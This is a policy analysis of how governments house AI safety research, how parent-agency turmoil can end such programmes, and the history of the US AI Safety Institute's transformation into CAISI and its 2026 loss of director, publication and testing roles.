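# Where Governments House AI Safety Research, and How Trouble in a Parent Agency Can End It

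## What a parent agency decides, and how often agencies end

Government AI safety research is publicly run or publicly funded study of how AI systems fail, what harm people could do with them, and how developers can keep them under control. Much of it is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or failures before its developer releases it. Two of the best-known programmes, one British and one American, date from 2023, and both opened as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American one was renamed again in 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

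Government AI safety research programmes almost always belong to a parent agency, or home, which is the department or agency that holds the programme's budget, employs its staff and directs its head. A programme can do good work and still lose its money or staff because of trouble elsewhere in the parent. This risk depends on what the parent controls, the programme's legal basis, and how often government agencies end.

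### What the parent controls

A parent agency controls a programme most directly through its budget. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, reviews nearly every agency's budget request before Congress sees it. A programme inside an agency must first persuade that agency's leaders to request its funds. A separate budget line helps protect the programme because legislators can see a cut to it. Without one, the agency head can often shrink the programme by moving money within a larger total.

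A research group's hiring rules and pay also depend on its parent agency. Most white-collar civil servants in the United States are paid on a common scale, the General Schedule, whose maximum is far below what AI companies pay researchers. Congress has loosened the rules for some agencies, including DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which can hire some scientists outside the usual system.

The parent's leaders normally choose the programme's head and can replace that person, so it matters who chooses the parent's leaders. Most heads of US agencies serve at the president's pleasure. Congress sometimes gives them fixed terms, usually of three to seven years, or requires a commission to include members of both parties. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) studied 423 agencies that the US government created between 1946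 and 1997 and counted 59 with fixed terms and 23 with party balance. Fixed terms can delay presidential control for less time than their length suggests. Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, whose work Lewis cites, found that presidents needed only about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments.

Legal powers differ just as much. A regulator can order a company to hand over documents, but an agency without such powers has to ask, and an AI developer can decline to share its model. Access to secrets also varies by agency. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, an evaluator needs colleagues with classified knowledge, and only an agency with cleared staff and secure computers can employ them.

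A parent agency may also decide whether research is published. A security agency may classify a finding, and a ministry may hold a report until its press office agrees. Governments can also control what officials tell the legislature. The 1996 OMB rules that Lewis describes required agencies to clear testimony and written answers to Congress in advance. Witnesses could answer questions frankly but were not supposed to volunteer opinions at odds with the president's programme.

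### Orders, statutes and appropriations

An executive creation is a programme that ministers, a president or an agency head set up and can also end. The Department of Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute this way in 2023, without an act of Congress.

A programme has a statutory basis when an act of the legislature creates it or orders it to exist, so that ending it takes another act. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission by law in the nineteenth century and abolished it by law in 1995, passing its remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Opponents of an agency created by the executive have to convince the president, but to end a statutory agency, as Lewis points out, they also have to convince the committees that wrote the law, the committees that grant the money and majorities in both chambers.

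An appropriation is the legislature's yearly grant of money, and it is separate from the law that creates a programme. An agency can therefore exist in law but have no money to pay its staff. In 1995 the incoming Republican majority in the US Congress denied an appropriation to the Bureau of Mines, which Congress had founded by law. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that the government dismantled the bureau within three months, eliminating more than 1,200 jobs. Congress moved the bureau's research on miners' health and safety to other agencies. Legislators can also stop one activity without closing the agency by using a funding rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids using money for a named purpose.

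A statute protects an agency less in Britain than in the United States. Lewis notes that legislating is much easier in parliamentary systems than under the American separation of powers, so a new majority can readily undo what the old one passed. A prime minister can also merge, split or abolish whole departments, largely through orders that need no new act. These are called machinery-of-government changes.

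### Kinds of home

Governments can house AI safety research in five main kinds of organization. A standards body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. Companies mostly adopt these voluntarily, and the body's staff work closely with industry.

A security or defence agency, such as the US National Security Agency or Britain's GCHQ, protects the state against attack or supports its armed forces. Its staff hold clearances and handle a lot of classified material.

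A science funder such as the US National Science Foundation pays researchers outside government, most of them at universities. Other scientists usually review their proposals, and the funder's programme officers manage the grants.

The centre of government consists of the offices that coordinate the departments and answer directly to the president or prime minister. Examples are the White House staff and the Cabinet Office in London.

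An independent body, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, has its own founding law and sits outside the ministries. Its leaders usually serve fixed terms, and many such bodies are headed by a board or commission.

### Collateral risk and its five routes

Collateral risk is the chance that a government cuts, silences or closes a programme because of something its parent agency or a sister programme did, rather than because of the programme's own work.

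The simplest way a research group can end is through the closure of its parent agency. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which had supervised the failed lenders, and divided its regulatory duties among three other bodies. All of the board's staff had to find a place in the new arrangement, whatever their part in the crisis. A recent example is the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 2025.

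When opponents punish a parent agency for a particular offence, they can also end unrelated work housed there. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) describes the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which the Eisenhower administration broke up in the 1950s. The bureau's cotton price forecasts had angered some members of Congress, and its community survey in Mississippi, which touched on race, had offended Southern conservatives. The bureau's other economists had worked on neither, but they lost their organisation too. DARPA's Information Awareness Office raises the same issue for research programmes.

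A blanket rule can hurt a programme that has offended no one. A hiring freeze, a percentage cut or a broadly worded rider applies to every programme in an agency, and the people who wrote the rule may never have heard of most of them. Limits that Congress put on military research during the Vietnam War worked this way.

The parent agency's main mission can also crowd out a programme that nobody is attacking. The programme's leaders lose yearly budget and staffing arguments to colleagues whose work is closer to the agency's purpose, or they produce findings that make that work look bad. Reactor safety researchers at the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power, were in this position.

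The fifth route is a dispute among the parent agency's leaders, or between the agency and an outside party such as another department or a company. A programme that tests a company's models depends on that company's cooperation, and can lose it because of a dispute that doesn't involve the programme, such as one over a contract.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these routes can add. Suppose a programme has a 4% chance each year of ending for its own reasons. Suppose also that its parent agency has a 5% chance each year of some upheaval, and that 30% of upheavals end the programme. The parent then adds a yearly risk of 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. The programme's chance of surviving five years is (0.96 × 0.985)^5, or about 76%, compared with 0.96^5, or about 82%, without the parent's share.

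The gap of six percentage points widens with time, and after ten years the figures are about 57% and 66%. It is also sensitive to the share of upheavals that end the programme, which is the least certain number. If that share were 60%, five-year survival would drop to about 70%. The calculation assumes that the two risks are independent and stay the same from year to year. Research on US agencies gives good reason to doubt that they stay the same, since the danger to an agency varies with its age and with elections.

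### How often agencies end

Scholars of public administration long believed that government agencies hardly ever end. Herbert Kaufman tested the idea in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 421 agencies he examined, 27 had ended, about 15% of those that existed in 1923. The comparison undercounts closures because it misses agencies created after 1923 and closed before 1973, and Kaufman acknowledged that his selection favoured continuity.

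Lewis's 2002 study removed that bias by following every agency from its creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, to list 426 agencies the government created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis then estimated what raises or lowers an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

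An agency's yearly risk of ending rose by about 67% when the White House passed to a different party from the one that held it when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power. It was highest, more than triple, for agencies that began under one party's full control and later faced full control by the other. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by the executive branch.

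According to Boin and colleagues, Lewis's 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, found that agencies ran a significantly lower risk of being terminated if they stood outside existing departments, had leaders with fixed terms, and had party limits on appointments. Lewis's 2004 article found that an agency created by statute was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to reach its fifteenth year than one created by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to reach its fiftieth. Agencies exempt from ordinary OMB budget review had close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, against about 20% for the rest.

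Most of the agencies that escaped budget review were government corporations such as Amtrak, or offices of the legislative and judicial branches, which have little in common with a research programme in a ministry. Fixed terms had the weakest effect. Agencies with them had a 35% chance of reaching fifty years, against 25% for those without, and the difference barely passed a lenient statistical test. Commissions without such protections were less durable than agencies with a single head. Fixed terms also protect an agency only as far as presidents and courts respect them, and in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions before their terms were up.

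Explanations of why insulation works also differ. The simplest is that it makes an agency harder to end, but Lewis thinks this is only part of the reason. In his view, agencies outside the president's control make policies closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to end them. He acknowledges that he assumes this link, because no measure of policy allows comparison across agencies. A statute may also show that a majority in Congress once cared about the agency. If part of the survival advantage comes from that support, a programme that acquired a statute without it would gain less than the averages suggest.

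An agency's risk of being closed also varies with its age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalysed the same data without temporary agencies, leaving 398, of which 227 (57%) had ended. It argues that politicians learn about an agency slowly, mostly from rare and visible failures, and wait for evidence before closing it because closure is difficult and hard to reverse. The theory predicts that the risk starts low, rises to a peak and then declines. The data roughly fit this pattern, with the peak at about five years in the raw figures and between five and twelve years in the fitted models. A young programme's parent agency, if it is also young, may therefore look safest just before the years when it is most likely to be closed.

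Contrary to common belief, Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the government ran large deficits, and that the risk differed among agencies created by the executive branch. They attribute the first finding to the short-term cost of shutting anything down. They estimate that agencies set up by a department's own order had about two-thirds the yearly risk of ending of those created by a president's executive order, and that statutory agencies had about a third.

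Boin and colleagues pose the most serious challenge to the idea that design protects agencies. They retested it on 63 organisations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term (1933 to 1936), only 16 of which still existed in 2007. The simple averages are consistent with Lewis. Organisations that Congress created by law lasted 36.9 years on average and the others 22.8, while those inside a cabinet department lasted 20.6 years and those outside one 32.3. But after the researchers controlled for other factors, statutory creation made no significant difference. The effects of some other features reversed with age. Independence from an existing organisation reduced the chances of survival for about the first five and a half years and improved them afterwards. Closeness to the president improved them for a little over four years and then reduced them.

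The party pattern also differed, with Democratic presidents and Congresses abolishing 83% of the organisations that died, even though their own party had founded them. The study covers 63 cases from a single economic emergency, so it cannot overturn results from more than 400 agencies. But it weakens any claim that one legal device works in all periods, and it shows that agencies can be closed without a change of party.

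All of these studies count agencies, whereas a government AI safety programme is usually a unit inside one. Lewis left out programmes and offices too small for the *Manual*, as well as educational and research institutions. He did not count a simple change of name, or the transfer of a whole agency to a new department, as an ending. Under those rules, the British institute's change of name and the American centre's two changes would not count as endings, even if each came with a mandate shift, a change in what the programme is told to work on. A budget cut that left the agency formally in existence would not count either.

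The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* summarises work by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell on programmes that Congress had passed. In each of its first ten years, such a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending, and a 1% chance of ending outright. After about a decade it became steadily safer. An AI safety unit that a department set up on its own lacks the legislative backing these programmes had, so its yearly chance of ending is probably higher than 1%.

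The agency studies are more useful for the parent's side of the calculation. Lewis's model covers 6,477 agency-years, each one year in the life of one agency, and 251 endings, or a little under 4% a year. That is close to the invented 5% for upheavals, though the real figure for upheavals would be higher than the one for endings, since a parent can survive a purge or a deep cut. No similar data supports the other invented number, the 30% of upheavals that kill the programme. When an agency ends, the government usually hands its functions to another body, as it did with the Bank Board, and none of these datasets records which of the agency's programmes went along.

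## The US AI Safety Institute at NIST, 2023–2025

NIST is the Department of Commerce's standards agency and the US government's measurement laboratory. It opened in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988. According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), it has about 3,400 employees and a similar number of guest researchers, students and postdocs. Its scientists set national standards for weights and measures and created a standard for DNA profiling. Five of them have won Nobel Prizes. NIST has no regulatory power, so its standards and guidelines are voluntary.

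NIST staff had worked on AI and its forerunners since at least the 1990s, first on information retrieval and speech recognition and later on bias in facial recognition. Congress built on that record in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directed NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. NIST already had a statutory basis for some AI work when the Biden administration was choosing where to put a safety institute.

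### Founding, authority and money

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023. Section 4.1 gave Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidance on AI safety. This included benchmarks for testing whether AI could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and procedures for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The section did not mention an institute, but the Commerce Department announced one a few days after the signing, while Raimondo was at the AI Safety Summit in Britain.

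Commerce placed the institute at NIST because Biden's order had already assigned NIST the work. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) described the institute as a way to carry out the department's new responsibilities, and Raimondo cited NIST's long history of developing standards. The executive branch therefore created the institute, and even the president's order did not require it.

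Congress's spending law for fiscal 2024, passed a few months later, included up to $10 million to establish the institute. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* called the money a down payment. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, two Democratic and two Republican senators welcomed it. The law named the institute, but only as an item in one year's budget.

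For fiscal 2025 NIST asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, almost five times the first grant. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) urged Congress to provide all of it. In July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) joined 50 groups, including the technology industry's trade association, in a letter asking the Senate Commerce Committee to write the institute into law. They argued that a statute would ensure companies of all sizes continued to have a voice in AI standards. Congress had not passed such a law when Biden left office.

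### What the standards home gave

NIST helped the institute most through its standing with industry. In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to work on testing methods. By that autumn it had about 280 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta joined, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not.

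In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which it would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the developers. Both companies signed voluntarily. NIST's lack of legal power probably made the agreements easier to reach, because a developer has less to fear from showing an unreleased model to a laboratory than to a regulator that could fine it.

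Nuclear and biological weapons were harder for a standards agency to handle, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and held by other departments. In response, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024, with itself as chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists initial members from four other departments: Defense, including the National Security Agency; Energy, including ten national laboratories; Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health.

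The members of TRAINS agreed to jointly develop evaluation methods and run risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, on subjects ranging from nuclear and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. This let the institute draw on the security agencies' expertise and equipment while its own staff, budget and chain of command stayed in the Commerce Department.

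The institute also led a trial test of one AI model with the British and Singaporean institutes, ahead of a meeting of allied institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) described the test as a proof of concept for international testing.

By the end of 2024 the institute had support in both parties. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told Bloomberg Government that NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to deliver technical services to the whole government, and industry groups whose members included Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were lobbying to make the institute permanent. But Ted Cruz, the incoming Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was a vocal critic of Biden's order.

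### What it withheld

The institute had no power to compel companies. Section 4.2 of Biden's order instead directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and red-team test results. By default, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological data. NIST was to write the testing guidance on which the reports would be based. The Secretary's power to demand the reports depended on the order, which the next president could revoke.

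The institute was also short of money. It had at most $10 million to run a new organisation that competed for engineers with the companies whose models it tested. NIST's CHIPS programme, which subsidised semiconductor factories and research, was far larger. In 2025 NIST took control of $7.4 billion in chip research funds alone, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing.

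NIST's buildings were also in poor condition. *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities* (Thomas, 2023) reported a National Academies finding that the agency needed hundreds of millions of dollars a year into the mid-2030s to reverse the decay, with photographs of corroded pipes and a leaking ceiling. Secure rooms matter more than the state of the buildings when evaluating weapons risks, and being housed in NIST limited the centre's work in this area. The duties that Commerce gave the centre in 2025 confine the evaluations it leads to unclassified ones. Biden's order had already divided the work similarly, making the Secretary of Energy responsible for tools to test whether AI output could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

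### The blows of early 2025

Trump's return in January 2025 gave Republicans the presidency and both chambers of Congress. In Lewis's data, agencies were more likely to end after such a change of party. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run a private standards organisation, and the institute was about to lose its leaders too.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. That removed the instructions to NIST and the reporting requirement on developers, but it did not undo the institute, as Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. Commerce had set up the institute, so ending it would take a decision about Commerce. In early February the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced that she was leaving. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted her parting message that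 the institute's future was bright, though the administration had not yet announced its plans.

A week later the administration sent a delegation to the AI Action Summit in Paris without any of the institute's staff. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported.

The greatest threat to the institute came from a personnel rule that makes probationary employees, mostly people in their first year in a federal job, much easier to dismiss than other staff. On the day Trump took office, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central staffing agency, sent departments a memo suggesting that they consider firing these employees. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its workforce, including 74 postdocs and more than half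 of the CHIPS programme's staff. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar figure but added that officials had not settled the final scope.

Nearly all of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was so new. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), called the memo an existential threat to the institute.

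The cut that followed on 3 March was much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them from the CHIPS offices, and Axios (2025) reported that no technical staff were among them. Three days later, Ball confirmed that the threat to the institute had not been carried out. Shortly before the dismissals, a federal court in California had ruled that the personnel office lacked authority to order agencies to fire people. By 6 March the office had also revised its memo to clarify that it was not ordering any firings. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reported both the ruling and the revision, but neither it nor Axios explained why NIST chose 73. One of the dismissed employees thought NIST was ignoring the ruling.

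Axios had described the planned firings as the administration targeting the institute. Ball saw them as an accident, because a rule aimed at new employees most affects whatever a government has recently started doing. The figures support Ball's view. The same plan would have removed postdocs and most of the people running a semiconductor programme, neither of which had anything to do with AI safety, and most of the actual losses were in the CHIPS offices. The episode is a clear case of collateral risk from a blanket rule. The absence from Paris is better evidence of hostility towards the institute's own subject.

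Howard Lutnick, the new Secretary of Commerce, had given some reason to expect a reprieve. At his confirmation hearing he praised NIST's scientists for their understanding of AI and said he wanted the light-touch, standards-based approach that had worked in cybersecurity. The institute's defenders also changed their arguments. In March, Brookings, a Washington think tank, called for making the institute a permanent part of the administration's AI plans. It dismissed the danger of AI destroying humanity as a speculative distraction and based its case on the risks from weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks.

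### The renaming and the two mandates

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". NIST's standards were voluntary, so they had not legally limited anyone. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that CAISI would remain within NIST and work with the agency's other AI programmes.

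Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks, which the House Science Committee later summarised. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes them more fully and has used "SI" in place of "AI" since the 2026 renaming. The table compares the tasks with the mandate Commerce announced in 2023 and the institute's work under that mandate.

| Duty | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 | Change |
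|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Lead the government's evaluation of the most advanced models | Lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Continued, narrower |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Continued |
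| Guidelines and standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Guidelines on security, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards | Continued, without "safety" |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | None | Dropped |
| Outside researchers | Test environments for studying emerging risks and known impacts | None | Dropped |
| Outside partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Industry's main point of contact in government | Narrowed |
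| Other agencies | Chair TRAINS | Develop evaluations with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies | Continued |
| Foreign governments | Align work with allied institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and seek US dominance of standards | Largely reversed |
| Foreign AI systems | None | Assess adversaries' models, their adoption abroad, and any back doors or covert influence | Added |

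The word "safety" does not appear in any of the six duties. Authentication of AI-generated content, which Nextgov says was a focus of Kelly's plans for the institute in 2024, also disappeared. The largest addition was the study of rival countries' AI, which in practice meant China's.

On 23 July 2025 the White House gave CAISI more work in its *2025 AI Action Plan*, a list of recommended policies for federal agencies. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from that December, counts seventeen tasks for CAISI in the plan. The plan asked the centre to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. The House committee's summary lists other tasks, many of them shared with other agencies. CAISI was to lead the evaluation of national security risks from frontier models, the most capable models, and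 to help government prepare for AI incidents and set security standards for data centres.

The plan also called for CAISI, the National Science Foundation and DARPA to prioritise research on interpretability (how AI systems work inside), control (keeping them under human direction) and robustness (resistance to attack). Interpretability and control are central to AI safety research, but neither was among the six tasks Lutnick gave CAISI, which focused on "demonstrable risks". The White House gave the centre a part in research on losing control of AI seven weeks after Commerce removed "safety" from its name. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the section on national security evaluations but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The plan stated presidential policy and appropriated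 no money.

The White House also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. Georgetown University's CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Congress had ordered NIST to write the framework, and no president could cancel that order alone, but a new administration could still seek to change the framework's contents.

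By December 2025 CAISI was recruiting engineers and biosecurity experts for offices in San Francisco and Washington, and leading companies were still giving it models to evaluate before release. Its projects included automated attacks on AI agents, tests of how well models find and exploit software flaws, and studies of how much AI raises people's productivity. None of the examples NIST listed concerned authenticating AI-generated content, and the only work on bias measured foreign political bias. Tests of Chinese models became routine. According to NIST, the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

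### Did the renaming end the mission or save it?

In an opinion piece that July, Paulo Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's words and the table support this view. The institute's announced partners had included civil society, but it became industry's contact point, and its role abroad changed from aligning tests with allies to opposing their regulations.

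Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the institute, disagreed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes its statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre's later work supports this view. It stayed in NIST and continued voluntary testing before release, and TRAINS grew to more than ten agencies by May 2026. International work also continued after the change of wording, since NIST lists a joint exercise that the British institute and the American centre carried out under the CAISI name.

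The two sides were judging different parts of the mandate. The second view fits the record better on the risk that someone uses AI to build a weapon or attack a network, because the testing continued and gained new tasks. Carvao is closer to the truth about synthetic content, public participation and the wider social effects of AI, which the new mandate left out. Party politics cannot explain all of that loss, because Britain dropped bias and disinformation from its own institute's remit in February 2025 under a government that had been in office since the previous July.

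It is harder to establish whether the new name saved the testing. Ball said in Bloomberg Government in 2024 that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or as cover for censorship, but that a Republican administration might allow more focused work on major risks than a Democratic one. The June 2025 mandate closely fits that prediction. Yet the institute had already survived the order's revocation and the staff cuts under its old name, and Lutnick had been praising NIST's AI work since January, so a quieter change of duties might have been enough to save the testing.

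Being part of NIST both helped and harmed the institute. NIST's reputation gave the institute allies in both parties, and NIST's lack of regulatory power suited Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted light-touch standards. But being there also exposed the institute's newly hired staff to a government-wide firing plan. Because no statute established the institute, Lutnick could also rewrite its duties without asking Congress. The administration used the same freedom again in 2026, when the centre went through dismissals, a halt to publication and a second change of name.

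## The US centre in 2026: Commerce, the White House and the security agencies

Between April and November 2026 the administration changed CAISI's director, its freedom to publish and its chain of command, none of which required an act of Congress. The official record is limited to a presidential order, a few NIST announcements, short statements from spokespeople and letters from members of Congress. Most explanations come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts sometimes conflict.

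### Collin Burns and the quarrel with Anthropic

CAISI's trouble began with a dispute in which it had no part. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. Other parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities.

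In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as CAISI's director, then dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started. In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote that Burns lost the job four days after taking it. Mitchell's sources said that Burns was still in the onboarding process when the department picked someone else.

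A Commerce spokesman said on the record that the department had selected Chris Fall, and praised his scientific leadership. An unnamed official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Neither gave a reason. Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that many people attributed the decision to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

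That explanation rests on circumstantial evidence, but it is the most plausible one. Burns had no time to do anything objectionable at CAISI. Commerce also knew where he had worked when it chose him, so the objection probably came from elsewhere in the administration. Commerce did not say it was worried about a director judging a recent employer's models, though a government might reasonably be. Officials usually handle such a conflict by recusing themselves from decisions about the company.

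If the reports are right, CAISI lost its director because another department and a company, Anthropic, had fallen out over the terms of military contracts. That is collateral risk by the fifth route, a dispute between government and an outside party. In the most obvious form of such a dispute, the company would withdraw its models from testing. Anthropic did not do so, and the administration instead removed the person who was to run the tests.

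### New agreements and a deleted page

Fall was an experienced science administrator. He had headed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He was advising the deputy secretary of commerce when he took over CAISI.

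CAISI at first expanded its work under Fall. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which had stayed out of the old institute's consortium. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could see what the underlying model could do. The agreements also supported testing in classified environments, which eased one of the limits of being housed in a standards agency.

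Later that month Commerce took the announcement down. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*, citing Reuters, reported that the link now returned an error message. Khanna was still asking for the justification in August.

The White House had meanwhile become interested in testing, largely because of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had held two meetings in late April, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and the other with technology trade groups. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use. A former federal official who had seen a draft presidential order told CyberScoop that the administration wanted more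 thorough testing than before, and that earlier evaluations had depended heavily on companies explaining their own products.

### What went to the security agencies

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Commerce appears once, as one of the departments and offices that the lead agencies had to consult, and CAISI does not appear.

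| Task in the June order | Who leads | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted through NIST's director |
| Deciding which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models" | The NSA's director | None |
| A voluntary scheme giving government access to those models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted through NIST's director |
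| A clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | None |

There was a good case for bringing in the NSA, whose staff know more than anyone at NIST about how states break into computer networks. Testing whether a model could help with such an attack may also reveal methods the government wants to keep secret.

The NSA already had its own AI unit. General Paul Nakasone, then its director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023, a few weeks before Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute. The center works to protect the AI systems that the military, the intelligence agencies and defence contractors use, mostly by sharing information about threats with companies and issuing guidance. In April 2024 it published advice on deploying AI systems securely, together with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries. CAISI, by contrast, mainly measures what new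 models can do. Trump's order assigns the new classified benchmarking to the NSA's director without naming a unit, so the AI Security Center is a likely place for it, but this has not been confirmed.

The order covers only cyber abilities. Trump did not reassign the testing for biological and chemical weapons that Lutnick had given CAISI in 2025. He also did not cancel CAISI's cyber work, so two parts of the government had instructions to test the same companies' models for the same abilities. The order contains a standard clause preserving any authority that Congress has granted to a department by law, but CAISI's testing duty came from the secretary's instructions, not from statute.

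### Who stopped the reports

A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The stated reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep evaluating models and sharing the results inside government.

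The administration neither confirmed nor denied this. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The instruction is not public, so its exact date and wording are unknown. But the main point is no longer in much doubt, because five months later the Associated Press stated as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

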